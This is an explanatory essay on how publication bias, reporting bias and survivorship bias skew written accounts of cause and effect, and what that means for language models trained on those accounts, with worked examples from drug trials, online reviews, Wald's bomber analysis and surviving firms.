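# How unpublished failures, folk beliefs and fiction distort what texts say about cause and effect, and whether language models can correct for it

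## How a written report of an action can mislead

A report of an action is a text that describes what someone did and what followed. Clinical trials produce such reports, and so does anyone who posts online about a diet. People learn much of what they believe about cause and effect from these reports, and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on them even more heavily. But the reports are a poor sample of what happens when people act, because failures often go unrecorded, people credit treatments for recoveries that happened by chance, and some reports describe events that never happened.

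Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation a little more probable. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of texts, such as good answers to users' questions. Developers now often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets a reward for the attempts that work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, attributes a growing share of recent progress to training after the first stage and to extra computation when the model is used. One way to judge the resulting model is by its calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated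 model gives each of many treatments a 70% chance of working, about 70% of them should work.

### Learning from other people's actions

Pretraining gives a model no chance to act. It never raises a price and watches what customers do, and some researchers think this bars it from learning cause and effect at all. The best-known version of the objection comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who worked out much of the modern mathematics of causation. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels:

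- Association, written P(y | x), is the probability of y given that one has seen x.
- Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y if one makes x happen.
- Counterfactuals concern what would have happened had someone acted differently.

Suppose a shop has only ever raised prices when demand was already high. Its records would show high prices alongside strong sales, and an owner relying on them might wrongly expect strong sales after doubling prices on a quiet Tuesday. Pearl concludes that no amount of passive observation (the first level) can by itself answer a question about an intervention (the second).

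*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this objection to virtually all of today's language models and calls the limit a mathematical impossibility that more data cannot overcome. In a related complaint, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* that language models can predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen. The success of reinforcement learning in mathematics did not change his view, because a system can compute the consequences of its actions there but has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world from experience.

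One reply is that text is full of other people's experience. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that an experiment is still evidence about cause and effect for someone who only reads about it. They tested the idea with an artificial agent that learned purely by imitating recorded behavior. In each recording, an expert faced five variables with unknown causal links, changed each one in turn to see its effects, and then used the findings to raise one chosen variable as high as possible. The recordings left out every system in which variable D influenced variable E. When the agent was later allowed to act for itself in systems where D was a major influence on E, it found the link and earned close to the best possible reward. The researchers also gave four worked examples of a similar puzzle to a language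 model that had only been pretrained. It could extend the strategy to a kind of case missing from the examples, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

When Mackenzie later asked about ChatGPT in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), Pearl conceded that the proof had overlooked the possibility that training text itself contains causal information. He compared the situation to learning from teachers who had learned from books and never experimented. He still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own.

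A model may not use interventions well even if its training data contains them. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small models on numerical records from artificial worlds in which a hidden factor made X and Y move in opposite directions, although raising X raised Y. Increasing the share of training examples that came from interventions, from none to all, did not make the models better at getting the direction right. Their accuracy depended instead on the evidence they were given when they answered. A model given only passive observations had the effect backwards in 29 of 50 worlds, while one given only interventions got 41 right. These are tiny models reading numbers, so the result may not carry over to large models reading prose, but it suggests that the presence of experiments in the training data is not enough to answer Pearl's original objection.

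The quality of the text matters even if the sceptics are right. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) conjectures that models succeed at causal questions by reciting causal facts from their training data. If so, a model's answers can be no better than those facts. If Lampinen and colleagues are right and models can learn more than that, the record still has to be fair. In their study, the expert tried every variable and the recordings kept every result, including those of interventions that did nothing, whereas ordinary writing is less complete.

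### From the attempt to the copy

A woman with a bad back takes a herbal remedy, and a week later the pain has gone or it hasn't. She may then write about it. If she does, other people may quote her, a search engine may rank her post highly, and a website may add the herb to its list of treatments for back pain. Training data contain the text that remains after this process, sometimes in many copies.

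At every step after the outcome, people can be more likely to pass on a success than a failure. The reporting filter is the chance that people write down and pass on a success, together with the chance that they do the same for a failure. If the two chances are equal, the reports are fewer than the events but still representative of them.

Written reports often mention successes more than failures. Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* used phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text and found "won the race" 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, though most races have at least as many losers as winners. Professional writing can be skewed too. *The clinical case report*, a review of doctors' published accounts of individual patients, cites a finding that only 5% of such reports in the *Lancet*, a leading medical journal, described a treatment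 that failed.

Unfavorable results from a formal trial can be left out or obscured at several points. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* follows trials of depression treatments and distinguishes four of these points. First, the whole study may stay unpublished (publication bias, covered in its own section below). Second, the article may leave out the disappointing measurements or promote a secondary measurement that came out well. Third, the authors may report the numbers accurately but describe them too favorably. Fourth, other researchers may cite the favorable studies more often, which matters for a language model because each citation adds more text about those studies.

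Copying can distort the record even when nobody prefers good news. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, built a mathematical model of text that people and machines keep learning from and adding to. In the model, unfiltered reuse gradually removes rare forms. When publishers do filter, the result depends on what they reward. The model deals with short sequences of words, so applying it to failure reports is speculative, but where such reports are already scarce, they seem likely to disappear first.

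### Selection, misattribution and invention

Selection means that the reports are true but some are missing. Gordon and Van Durme repeat a story that Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous. Its records were accurate, but the only people it had on file from that period were famous.

In misattribution, a writer reports a real outcome but credits the wrong cause. For example, a woman takes a herb for back pain, the pain goes away on its own, as it often does, and she posts that the herb cured it. A fact-checker could confirm that she bought the herb and recovered, and still miss that the herb didn't cause the recovery.

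Novels, fake reviews and fraudulent datasets can describe invented events. Checking helps in these cases, at least in principle, because someone can look for the reported event and find that it never happened.

It can be hard to tell whether reports mislead because some are fake or because people with certain results are more likely to write them. de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*, compared Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with a clinical trial in which participants received the same book. At about six months, 93% of the reviewers who gave figures (64 of 69) reported losing 10 kilograms or more, compared with 27% of the trial participants (19 of 71). Fake reviews could explain this gap, but the researchers reasoned that fakes would cluster in time, for instance around a new edition. When they split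 the reviews into ten periods between 1996 and 2012, they found a similar exaggeration in all ten. This suggests that people who lost a lot of weight were more likely to write reviews.

Errors can also be random or systematic. If a hundred people misremember how long their colds lasted, some guessing too high and others too low, their errors are random and the average will be about right, more so with a thousand people. Errors are systematic when they are wrong in the same direction or follow one rule. If everyone counts from the day they took a remedy instead of the day they fell ill, every figure is too short, and another thousand reports with the same mistake will only make the wrong answer look better established.

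Misattribution tends to be systematic, since people who take a remedy and recover rarely credit anything else. Invented reports can err in different directions, or follow a convention and err in the same one. Selection is harder to classify because no single statement is false, but the surviving reports all bias readers' conclusions in the same direction. As with other systematic errors, more reports don't correct this.

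### A useless remedy with 81% good reviews

Suppose 100 people take a remedy that does nothing, and 30 of them recover anyway. Half of those 30 post about the remedy, as do one in twenty of the 70 who don't recover. Another 100 people with the same illness take nothing. Thirty of them also recover, but none of the 100 posts about not taking a remedy.

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Reports of recovery | Reports of failure |
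|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the remedy | 30 | 70 | 15 | 3.5 |
| Took nothing | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 18.5 reports (an average over many such groups), 15 praise the remedy, which is 81%, although nobody lied about what happened to them.

In general, if a share *p* of users succeed, and people report successes with probability *s* and failures with probability *f*, then the share of successes among the reports is

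*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The effect is easier to see in odds. The true odds of recovery are 30 to 70, and the filter multiplies them by *s*/*f*, here 10, to give 300 to 70. The distortion depends only on this ratio. With a million users instead of a hundred, there would be 150,000 positive reports and 35,000 negative ones, and the positive share would still be 81%.

De Barra and colleagues give the same formula for outcomes that come in degrees, such as kilograms lost. If *d*(*x*) is how common each outcome is and *f*(*x*) is the chance that a person with outcome *x* reports it, readers see outcomes in proportion to *d*(*x*)*f*(*x*). This distortion occurs even though their model assumes an unlimited supply of honest informants. A ratio of 10 is not unreasonably high. Taken at face value, the Atkins figures imply that people who lost 10 kilograms or more were about 35 times as likely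 to post their results as people who lost less. The true ratio may well be smaller, since reviewers still on a diet after six months probably differ from trial participants.

A reader who knew that successes were ten times as likely to be reported as failures could correct for this by counting each failure report ten times, which brings the success rate back down to 30%. But the reports don't include that ratio, and the same 81% could appear if the remedy really worked that often and successes and failures were equally likely to be reported.

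Even a reader who worked out the 30% would need the second row of the table to see that the remedy is useless. Contingency is how much more often an outcome occurs with a supposed cause than without it, and here it is 30% minus 30%, or zero. The filter hid most of the failures, but the untreated recoveries were never recorded, and without them the remedy seems to have caused all 30 recoveries among the people who took it. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that language models learn causes much as experimenters do, using text from many different contexts to find which circumstances make a difference to what follows. But that method needs cases where the supposed cause is absent, and people seldom write those up.

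The example also puts numbers on Sutton's complaint, because a model could predict these reports with perfect calibration and still be badly wrong about recovery. After seeing a great many of them, the model should predict an 81% chance that the next one will praise the remedy, and pretraining rewards that prediction. But if a sick person asks how likely recovery is after taking the remedy, the right answer is 30%.

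Researchers disagree about how far this carries over to real models. One view is that models inherit the distortion, so their answers are as overly optimistic as their training texts. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) argues this for scientific literature and proposes ways to test it. Another view is that models learn to give a report less weight because of its source, its kind or the filter it probably passed through. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) offers early, encouraging evidence from the typical colors of objects that very large models can overcome some biases in what people mention. The third view is that models cannot recover outcomes that nobody wrote down, so someone has to supply them from outside the text.

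## Experiments whose null results go unpublished

A controlled experiment fixes one of the problems with the useless remedy by including the untreated cases that nobody posts about online. Researchers give the treatment to some people and withhold it from others, usually at random, and record recoveries in both groups. This should make experiments the most trustworthy reports of actions in a language model's training text. But researchers are less likely to write up an experiment, and journals are less likely to print it, when the treatment made no visible difference.

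A null result is a study outcome that shows no detectable effect, which usually means no statistically significant one. Researchers calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they saw, and by convention they call the difference significant if that would happen less than 5% of the time. A null result doesn't prove that a treatment does nothing, since a small study of an effective treatment will often produce one.

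In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal gave the missing studies their usual name, the "file drawer", after the place where researchers supposedly keep them. He warned that, in the extreme case, journals might contain only the 5% of studies in which chance had produced a significant result, while the other 95% stayed in file drawers. Lee describes leaving studies unpublished as sensible triage for its time, because finding a record of someone else's failed experiment could take more work than repeating the experiment.

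### How a null result disappears

Most null results seem never to be submitted to a journal. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) could check this in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* because they had a full list of the experiments run through a US program called TESS. The program pays for survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, selects proposals by peer review and archives them all. The researchers traced what became of 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, emailing the experimenters when they could find no paper.

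About 60% of the experiments that supported most of their authors' hypotheses had been published, compared with 20% of those with null results. Authors had never written up 65% of the null results. Among the experiments they did write up, those with stronger results were not significantly more likely to be published. Poor quality is unlikely to explain the gap, since TESS had reviewed every proposal and required samples large enough to detect an effect.

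Twenty-six researchers gave detailed reasons for not writing up their null results. Fifteen thought the result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting, and nine had turned to other projects. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit, so a reader of the literature would find these weaker studies but not the stronger ones with null results.

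Moniz, Druckman and Freese found the same pattern among later applicants to the program. Statistical significance strongly affected whether scholars wrote and submitted a paper, but not whether a submitted paper got published. Journals may still be partly responsible for the missing null results, because authors who expect a rejection don't submit, and the null results they do submit may be unusually interesting.

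A null result can also be published as a success. Before a drug trial starts, the company tells the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which measurement will decide the outcome and how it will analyze the data. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared the FDA's files with the journal articles on the same trials. Two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine had failed by the FDA's standard. The only article about them combined the two and used a different method to account for patients who dropped out, which produced a statistically significant benefit. The abstract reported that benefit, but the article didn't mention the two separate failures until the fifth page of the results. When Turner and colleagues combined the trials using the original method, the benefit was small and statistically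 indistinguishable from zero.

Researchers can also produce a false positive by trying analyses until one gives a significant result. Suppose a team tests a useless pill and measures pain, sleep, mood, mobility and days off work. If the five measurements are independent, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 20 measurements it is 64%. A paper that reports only the significant measurement contains no false numbers, but it leaves out the study's null results.

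Economists often run placebo tests, in which they look for an effect where there shouldn't be one, for instance on people a policy never reached. Here they want a null result, because it supports the paper's method. Marginal Revolution's *Selective reporting of placebo tests in top economics journals* (2023) reproduces the abstract of a study of such tests in 377 papers. If there was nothing to find, chance should have made 2.5% of the tests significant in the same direction as the paper's main result. The actual share was 1.29%, so roughly half of these unwelcome results were missing. Researchers seem to leave out whatever they would rather not have found, which in most research is a null result.

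### Why the published effects are too large

Missing null results also distort the studies that remain. Researchers often give an effect size in standard deviations (written *d*). A *d* of 0.20 means the average treated person ends up a fifth of a standard deviation better off than the average untreated person. Chance makes each study's estimate miss the true effect, and the standard error is the typical size of the miss.

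Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 0.20 and a study estimates it with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means above 0.294, ignoring the very rare significant estimates in the wrong direction. A study that estimates the effect correctly, at 0.20, therefore counts as a null result, and a study reaches significance only if it overestimates the effect by more than 47%.

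To find the average of the significant estimates, let δ be the true effect, σ the standard error and *c* the distance from the true effect to the threshold in standard errors, here (0.294 − 0.20)/0.15 = 0.627. Then the average is

δ + σ × φ(*c*) / (1 − Φ(*c*)),

where φ is the height of the bell curve at *c* and 1 − Φ is the area to the right of it. This gives 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.328/0.265, or about 0.385, nearly twice the truth. Larger studies suffer much less:

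| Participants (approx.) | Standard error | Smallest significant estimate | Share of studies reaching it | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.15 | 0.294 | 27% | 0.385 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.196 | 52% | 0.277 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.098 | 98% | 0.203 |

Selective publication distorts the average estimate even when some null results are published. If the 180-person studies that miss significance are a tenth as likely to be published as those that reach it, the average published estimate is about 0.33.

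More worryingly, a reader who sees only the published studies could hardly tell the working treatment from a useless one. If a treatment's true effect is zero, 2.5% of the 180-person studies will still be significant in the hoped-for direction, and their estimates will average about 0.35, close to the working treatment's published average of 0.385. The clearest difference is the share of studies that go unpublished, which is 73% for the working treatment and 97.5% for the useless one. A few large published studies would be enough to tell the two treatments apart, but adding more small ones would not help.

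### How strong the filter is

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) makes something close to a controlled comparison between 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan of a study and agrees to publish it before anyone knows the results, so authors have no reason to hide a null result or make it look positive. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

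Converted to odds, as for the remedy reviews, 44% is about 0.8 to 1 and 96% is 24 to 1. If the filter explained the whole gap, a supportive result would be about 30 times as likely as an unsupportive one to reach an ordinary journal. That ratio is probably too high, because researchers may choose the new format for hypotheses they doubt, such as when re-testing a disputed finding. The TESS figures give a ratio of 3 (60% against 20%), but they count only whole studies that went unpublished, whereas the gap in psychology also includes switched outcomes and repeated analyses.

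The largest measurement comes from political science. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used a language model to code 101,475 articles from 156 journals, after checking that it coded articles better than trained graduate students. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract and 1.7% reported only null results. The share reporting only null results barely changed between 2010 and 2024. Even among articles with preregistration, where researchers publicly record their plan before they know the results, it was only 6.3%.

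These shares don't reveal how many null results there were to begin with, so Briggs and colleagues had to estimate that. They assumed that three quarters of the hypotheses political scientists test are true and that a test detects a true effect 25% of the time, a figure from earlier research. A test of a false hypothesis comes out significant 5% of the time. The expected share of null results is then

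1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80.

If each test had an 80% chance of a null result, a study with five independent tests would get five nulls about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). To match the 1.7% in the journals, an all-null study could have only about a 3.8% chance of appearing with any of its nulls in the abstract, assuming that every study with a significant result appears. Under other plausible assumptions, significant results are between about ten and a hundred times as likely to appear as null ones. The exact figure depends heavily on guesses about how often political scientists' hypotheses are right, but the 1.7% is hard to explain without some filtering. Even if half of all hypotheses were true and tests detected true effects half the time, about 70% of results would be null.

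Companies must give the regulator the results of every antidepressant trial, so nobody has to guess what went unpublished. For 12 drugs approved between 1987 and 2002, journals accurately reported nearly all the trials that the regulator considered positive, but only 4 of the 37 that it did not. The average benefit over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the regulator's files, so a doctor who relied on the journals would have overestimated the drugs' benefit by about a third.

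For four newer drugs, approved between 2008 and 2013, Turner and colleagues found that 7 of the 15 trials that were not positive had been reported accurately, and that the gap was smaller, 0.29 against 0.24. They think that new rules requiring companies to register trials and post results played a major role. The newer trials were also three times as large (a median of about 440 patients, up from about 148), which by the arithmetic above would have reduced the exaggeration on its own. The gap vanished when the researchers counted only the doses that the regulator had clearly approved, but this is limited reassurance, since the regulator approves the doses that did well in trials.

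Machine learning research has the same problem. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 articles that compared machine learning with traditional methods for solving the equations of fluid flow and related problems. Machine learning did better in 76 of them and worse in four. But 60 of the 76 used a weak baseline, either a traditional program run at much higher accuracy, and so more slowly, or a method that experts knew to be slow. When McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the traditional method did better in seven. In one of the other three, machine learning's speed advantage fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold.

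They also looked for unreported negative results. Physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique, are slower than traditional methods, and their users generally know this. Of 60 papers applying them to fluids, only 7 compared their speed with that of a traditional method. Of the 76 papers that reported outperforming a traditional method, 80% mentioned speed or computing requirements in the abstract. The difference is partly due to selection, because the review only included papers that compared speeds. The 7 out of 60 still suggests that unfavorable results go unreported, although some authors may have skipped the comparison because the result was already well known.

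### Correcting for studies that nobody can see

Researchers usually have no regulator's file to consult, so they have to use the studies they can see to estimate what is missing. They do this most often in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies of one question.

Rosenthal asked how many hidden studies with an average effect of zero it would take to cancel a published finding. If the number was implausibly large, he saw little reason to worry about them. *File Drawer Effect*, a set of university course notes, quotes his conclusion that a large enough body of studies safely rules out the file drawer as an explanation. Parapsychologists have used the argument too. *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* cites a calculation that it would take 2,414 unpublished studies to cancel the positive results in one of their databases. It also cites Scargle's objection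 that such calculations wrongly assume that the hidden studies have an average effect of zero.

A small example shows why Scargle's objection matters. Suppose that researchers run 2,000 experiments on effects that don't exist, and journals publish only the 50 (2.5%) that are significant in the hoped-for direction. Selective publication then fully accounts for the published evidence, with 1,950 studies left in the file drawer. Yet Rosenthal's formula gives about 5,000 as the number of unpublished studies needed to cancel that evidence. The figure is too high because the formula assumes that unpublished results average zero, whereas removing the luckiest results leaves the rest averaging slightly below zero. A careful reader who compared the two numbers would wrongly rule out the file drawer as the explanation.

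Researchers can check for missing studies with a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimate against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the true effect and small ones should scatter widely on both sides, forming a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one corner of the funnel is empty. Some methods also fit a line through the points to estimate the effect that an infinitely large study would find.

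A lopsided funnel plot is evidence of unpublished studies only if the true effect is unrelated to the size of the study. Bergman and Chowanajin (2026), in *Characterizing the File Drawer*, found signs that among programs that text or phone parents about their children's schooling, the larger studies had smaller true effects. Perhaps small programs are easier to run well. The funnel would then look lopsided even if researchers had published everything.

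A funnel plot can also look symmetrical when many trials are missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found no visible asymmetry in the published trials of any of the 12 older antidepressants, although 23 of the 74 trials were unpublished. There were only about four published trials per drug, which made asymmetry hard to see.

Selection models try to estimate the filter itself. van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, describe it with a single number, ω:

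ω = (chance that a nonsignificant result is published) / (chance that a significant result is published).

This is the inverse of the ratio in the remedy example, and statisticians who know it can apply the same correction. Scientific papers, unlike the reviews, provide some evidence of its value because the publication filter has a known threshold, 1.96 standard errors. Without the filter, results just below the threshold should be about as common as results just above it. If a collection has 1,000 results just above the threshold and 100 just below, ω is probably about 0.1. People who post about their bad backs have no agreed threshold for a recovery worth mentioning, so this method can't correct their reports.

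To recover the full spread of results, van Zwet and colleagues also have to assume that it follows a particular family of smooth curves. Their selection component accounts for missing results but not for altered ones. If researchers nudge an estimate from just below the significance threshold to just above it, the same jump appears even though no null result is missing.

Because these methods rest on different assumptions, they can give different answers for the same set of studies. Some statisticians therefore fit several models and average their estimates, giving more weight to the models that predicted the data better. One model might assume that the treatment works and journals filter out null results, another that it works and journals don't filter, and others that it has no effect. Averaging avoids the need to pick a single model, but the result is still unreliable if none of the models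 is roughly right.

Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses*, corrected more than 68,000 meta-analyses from four fields. These are the medians before and after:

| Field | Effect size (*d*) | Probability that there is an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.20 → 0.07 | 99.9% → 29.7% |
| Psychology | 0.37 → 0.26 | 98.9% → 55.7% |
| Environmental sciences | 0.62 → 0.43 | 99.8% → 70.7% |
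| Medicine | 0.24 → 0.13 | 38.0% → 29.7% |

Bartoš and colleagues conclude that publication bias is worst in economics and mildest in medicine. The changes in the estimated probability that an effect exists support this, but the changes in effect size fit it less well. Correcting for the bias shrank the typical effect by 46% in medicine, compared with 30% in psychology. The probabilities also had less room to fall in medicine. Medical meta-analyses contained about nine estimates each, compared with about 280 in economics, so they seldom provided strong evidence of an effect even before the correction.

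### Evidence for a weaker filter

*Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) found that many null results do become public. The researchers started from the plans that economists record in a public registry before they run randomized trials. They collected over 5,000 hypotheses from 318 studies and searched for the results eight to nine years later. Only 42% of the hypotheses had a public result, but 64% of those results were null.

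The researchers then asked a random selection of the authors for the missing results. Sending them a partly completed form raised the share of hypotheses with a public result by about six percentage points, and the new results were null about as often as the old ones. Authors explained some of the remaining gaps, and in about half of these cases the program had never properly run or had produced no data. On this evidence, results in economics trials go missing mainly because projects collapse or authors lose interest, not because they were null. The results that authors still refused to supply could be different.

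This finding and the 1.7% in political science could both be true of the same literature, because the two teams counted different things. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues counted a hypothesis as reported if its result was publicly available at all, while Briggs and colleagues counted what authors put in the abstract. The trials averaged about 16 hypotheses each, so a paper could report eleven nulls in its tables and mention only the five successes in its abstract. Briggs and colleagues note that researchers very often stop at the abstract, and those readers would still see a filtered set of results.

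The filter may also be weakening. In *Characterizing the File Drawer*, Bergman and Chowanajin used registries and funders' records to track down unwritten trials, and found that researchers still wrote up nonsignificant effects on test scores at high rates. In *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025), Moniz and colleagues repeated the TESS study with later projects and found that scholars still leave null results unwritten, but substantially less often than in the previous decade.

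Meta-analyses may undo some of the bias. Žanko and Culina, in *The significance gap*, examined 359 ecology papers from leading journals and found at least one significant result in 98.9% of them. The papers reported a median of 30 results each, and about half of all the individual results were significant, so nearly every paper would contain at least one even if significant results were spread randomly across papers. In 17,879 studies that other ecologists had used in meta-analyses, only 41.1% of the individual results were significant. In the leading journals, results in the main text were significant more often than those in the supplements (60.1% against 48.5%), which suggests that meta-analyses dilute the bias by including less prominent results.

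They can't find results that nobody published, though. The two sets of ecology papers also reported different kinds of quantities, which may account for part of the difference. Žanko and Culina themselves cite an estimate that two thirds of the significant averages in ecological meta-analyses lose significance after correction for publication bias.

The filter matters less to readers who want only the direction of an effect than to those who want a result that will replicate. van Zwet and colleagues assembled 16 collections of results, covering about 180,000 studies. The share of significant results ranged from 33% in a database of systematic medical reviews to 87% in results extracted by software from biomedical papers. After correcting for the filter, they found that a significant result usually has the direction of the effect right, even though an exact repeat of the study would often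 fail to reach significance. For the 180-person study, about one in 500 significant results would point in the wrong direction, but a repeat would have only a 27% chance of reaching significance.

Published experiments are therefore a more reliable guide to which treatments help than to how much they help, assuming that the treatments do something. Van Zwet and colleagues think that effects of exactly zero are rare and that no finite study could tell them from tiny ones anyway. Bartoš and colleagues treat "no effect" as a real possibility and in economics find it more likely than not. For a treatment whose true effect is 0.01, the two positions have much the same practical implications. The published direction may well be right, but a patient who relied on the published size would be badly misled.

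## Success stories that leave out the failures

Readers can email a researcher for the result of an unpublished experiment, but many other failures leave nobody to ask. Survivorship bias means drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted or succeeded because the others left no record. Cicero described an early example in *On the Nature of the Gods*, written in 45 BC. Someone showed Diagoras, a Greek known as "the atheist", a temple's pictures of people who had made vows to the gods and survived storms at sea. Diagoras asked where the pictures of the people who had drowned were.

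Francis Bacon, the English philosopher, retold the story in the *Novum Organum* (1620) to warn that people who have adopted an opinion notice what supports it and neglect the rest, a habit he blamed for astrology and other superstitions. He also changed the question, according to a note in the James Lind Library's *Bacon F (1645)*. Cicero's Diagoras asks about people who drowned, while Bacon's version asks about people who drowned after making vows. Bacon's question is better, because the drowning of sailors who never made a vow is no evidence that vows fail. It still leaves out the sailors who survived without a vow. Like the untreated patients in the remedy example, they had no reason to leave a record.

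### What Wald worked out about damaged aircraft

The best-known modern example is a story about Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. In the popular version, officers notice that returning bombers have many bullet holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so they plan to armor the fuselage. Wald tells them to armor the engines, because planes hit there don't come back.

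In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found very little evidence for the dramatic parts of the story. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and describe no argument with officers. But Casselman later added a postscript quoting W. Allen Wallis, who had run Wald's group. Wallis recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald had devised methods to estimate how vulnerable each part was. So the core of the story seems to be true, and Wald noted in one memorandum that such estimates can guide the placing of armor.

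Most of the memoranda deal with a different problem, which is how likely a hit is to bring down a plane when analysts can count hits only on the planes that return. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, gives an example in which 400 planes go out and 380 return:

| Hits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes returning | 320 | 32 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

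Assume that enemy fire brought down all 20 missing planes, and that a plane has the same chance, *q*, of surviving each hit. Wald imagined the same battle fought with dummy bullets, so that every plane returns and analysts can count all the hits. With real bullets, only a share *q*² of the planes with two hits would get home. The 20 planes that did return with two hits therefore stand for 20/*q*² planes in the imaginary battle. The same reasoning works for every other number of hits, and the totals have to add up to the 80 planes that did not return unharmed:

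32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80.

The solution is *q* = 0.851, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing the plane down. Wald could calculate this only because he knew how many planes had set out. Without that number, the 80 on the right would be unknown and the equation would have no single solution. People who read success stories usually don't know how many others tried.

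The answer also depends on every hit being equally dangerous. When Wald let each hit weaken the plane by an uncertain amount, he got a range instead of a single figure. In a slightly different example, the chance of surviving the first hit was between 84% and 97%.

Working out which parts are vulnerable takes still more outside information. If all the holes in returning planes are in one part, the enemy may never hit the other part, or every hit there may be fatal. Wald showed that analysts cannot tell which is true from the damage on returning planes. He suggested finding out where shots land from the spread of the guns' fire, or by firing dummy bullets at a plane. In an example with invented data, the engines should have taken 24.8% of the hits from 20-millimeter cannon, given their size, but they had only 14% of the cannon hits on returning planes. Wald calculated that a cannon hit on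 an engine had a 53% chance of bringing the plane down, the highest for any combination of weapon and part. According to CNA, the research organization that published the memoranda in 1980, analysts used his methods on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

### Why surviving firms make gambling look wise

Jerker Denrell, who studies organizations, applied the same idea to business in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn by watching other firms, but they can watch only those still in business, and books and the press concentrate on the most successful of these. Denrell argued that managers therefore see too few failures and come to overrate risky practices.

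Suppose 500 firms choose a safe plan that returns 5%. Another 500 take a gamble that returns 40% one time in five and otherwise loses everything.

| | Safe plan | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Firms at the start | 500 | 500 |
| Firms that survive | 500 | 100 |
| Average return among survivors | 5% | 40% |
| Average return among all firms | 5% | −72% |

The true average return for the gamble is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × (−100%), a loss of 72%. But anyone who studied the 100 best-performing firms would find that all of them had gambled. That finding would be accurate, and useful to someone who needed a 40% return whatever the risk, since no firm got one from the safe plan. It would be terrible advice for anyone else. A reader who knew that equal numbers of firms had chosen each plan could reason as Wald did and infer from the 500 safe survivors and 100 surviving gamblers that four fifths of the gamblers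 had failed.

A risky practice can look better than a cautious one even when their average returns are the same. If a cautious practice always returns 5%, and a risky one gains 35% or loses 25% with equal probability, both average 5%. But if firms that lose more than 20% close, all the surviving firms that took the risk will show gains of 35%, and the risky practice will seem to add 30 percentage points.

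Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker described these founders as unusually persistent and good at winning support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that someone would also need those qualities to fail spectacularly, because a bad project loses much more money if its founder refuses to give up and persuades others to invest.

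Finding the failures may not be enough, because people describe the same behavior differently once they know how it turned out. Denrell told Krakovsky that people tend to call a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't. Even a text that recorded every failure could therefore give the false impression that vision leads to success and recklessness to failure, when both words describe the same behavior.

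Copying the firms that have lasted longest may not help either. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall as selection continues. This can happen if luck lasts and is occasionally enormous, since after many rounds most survivors may be there because of luck.

### Returns with and without the closed funds

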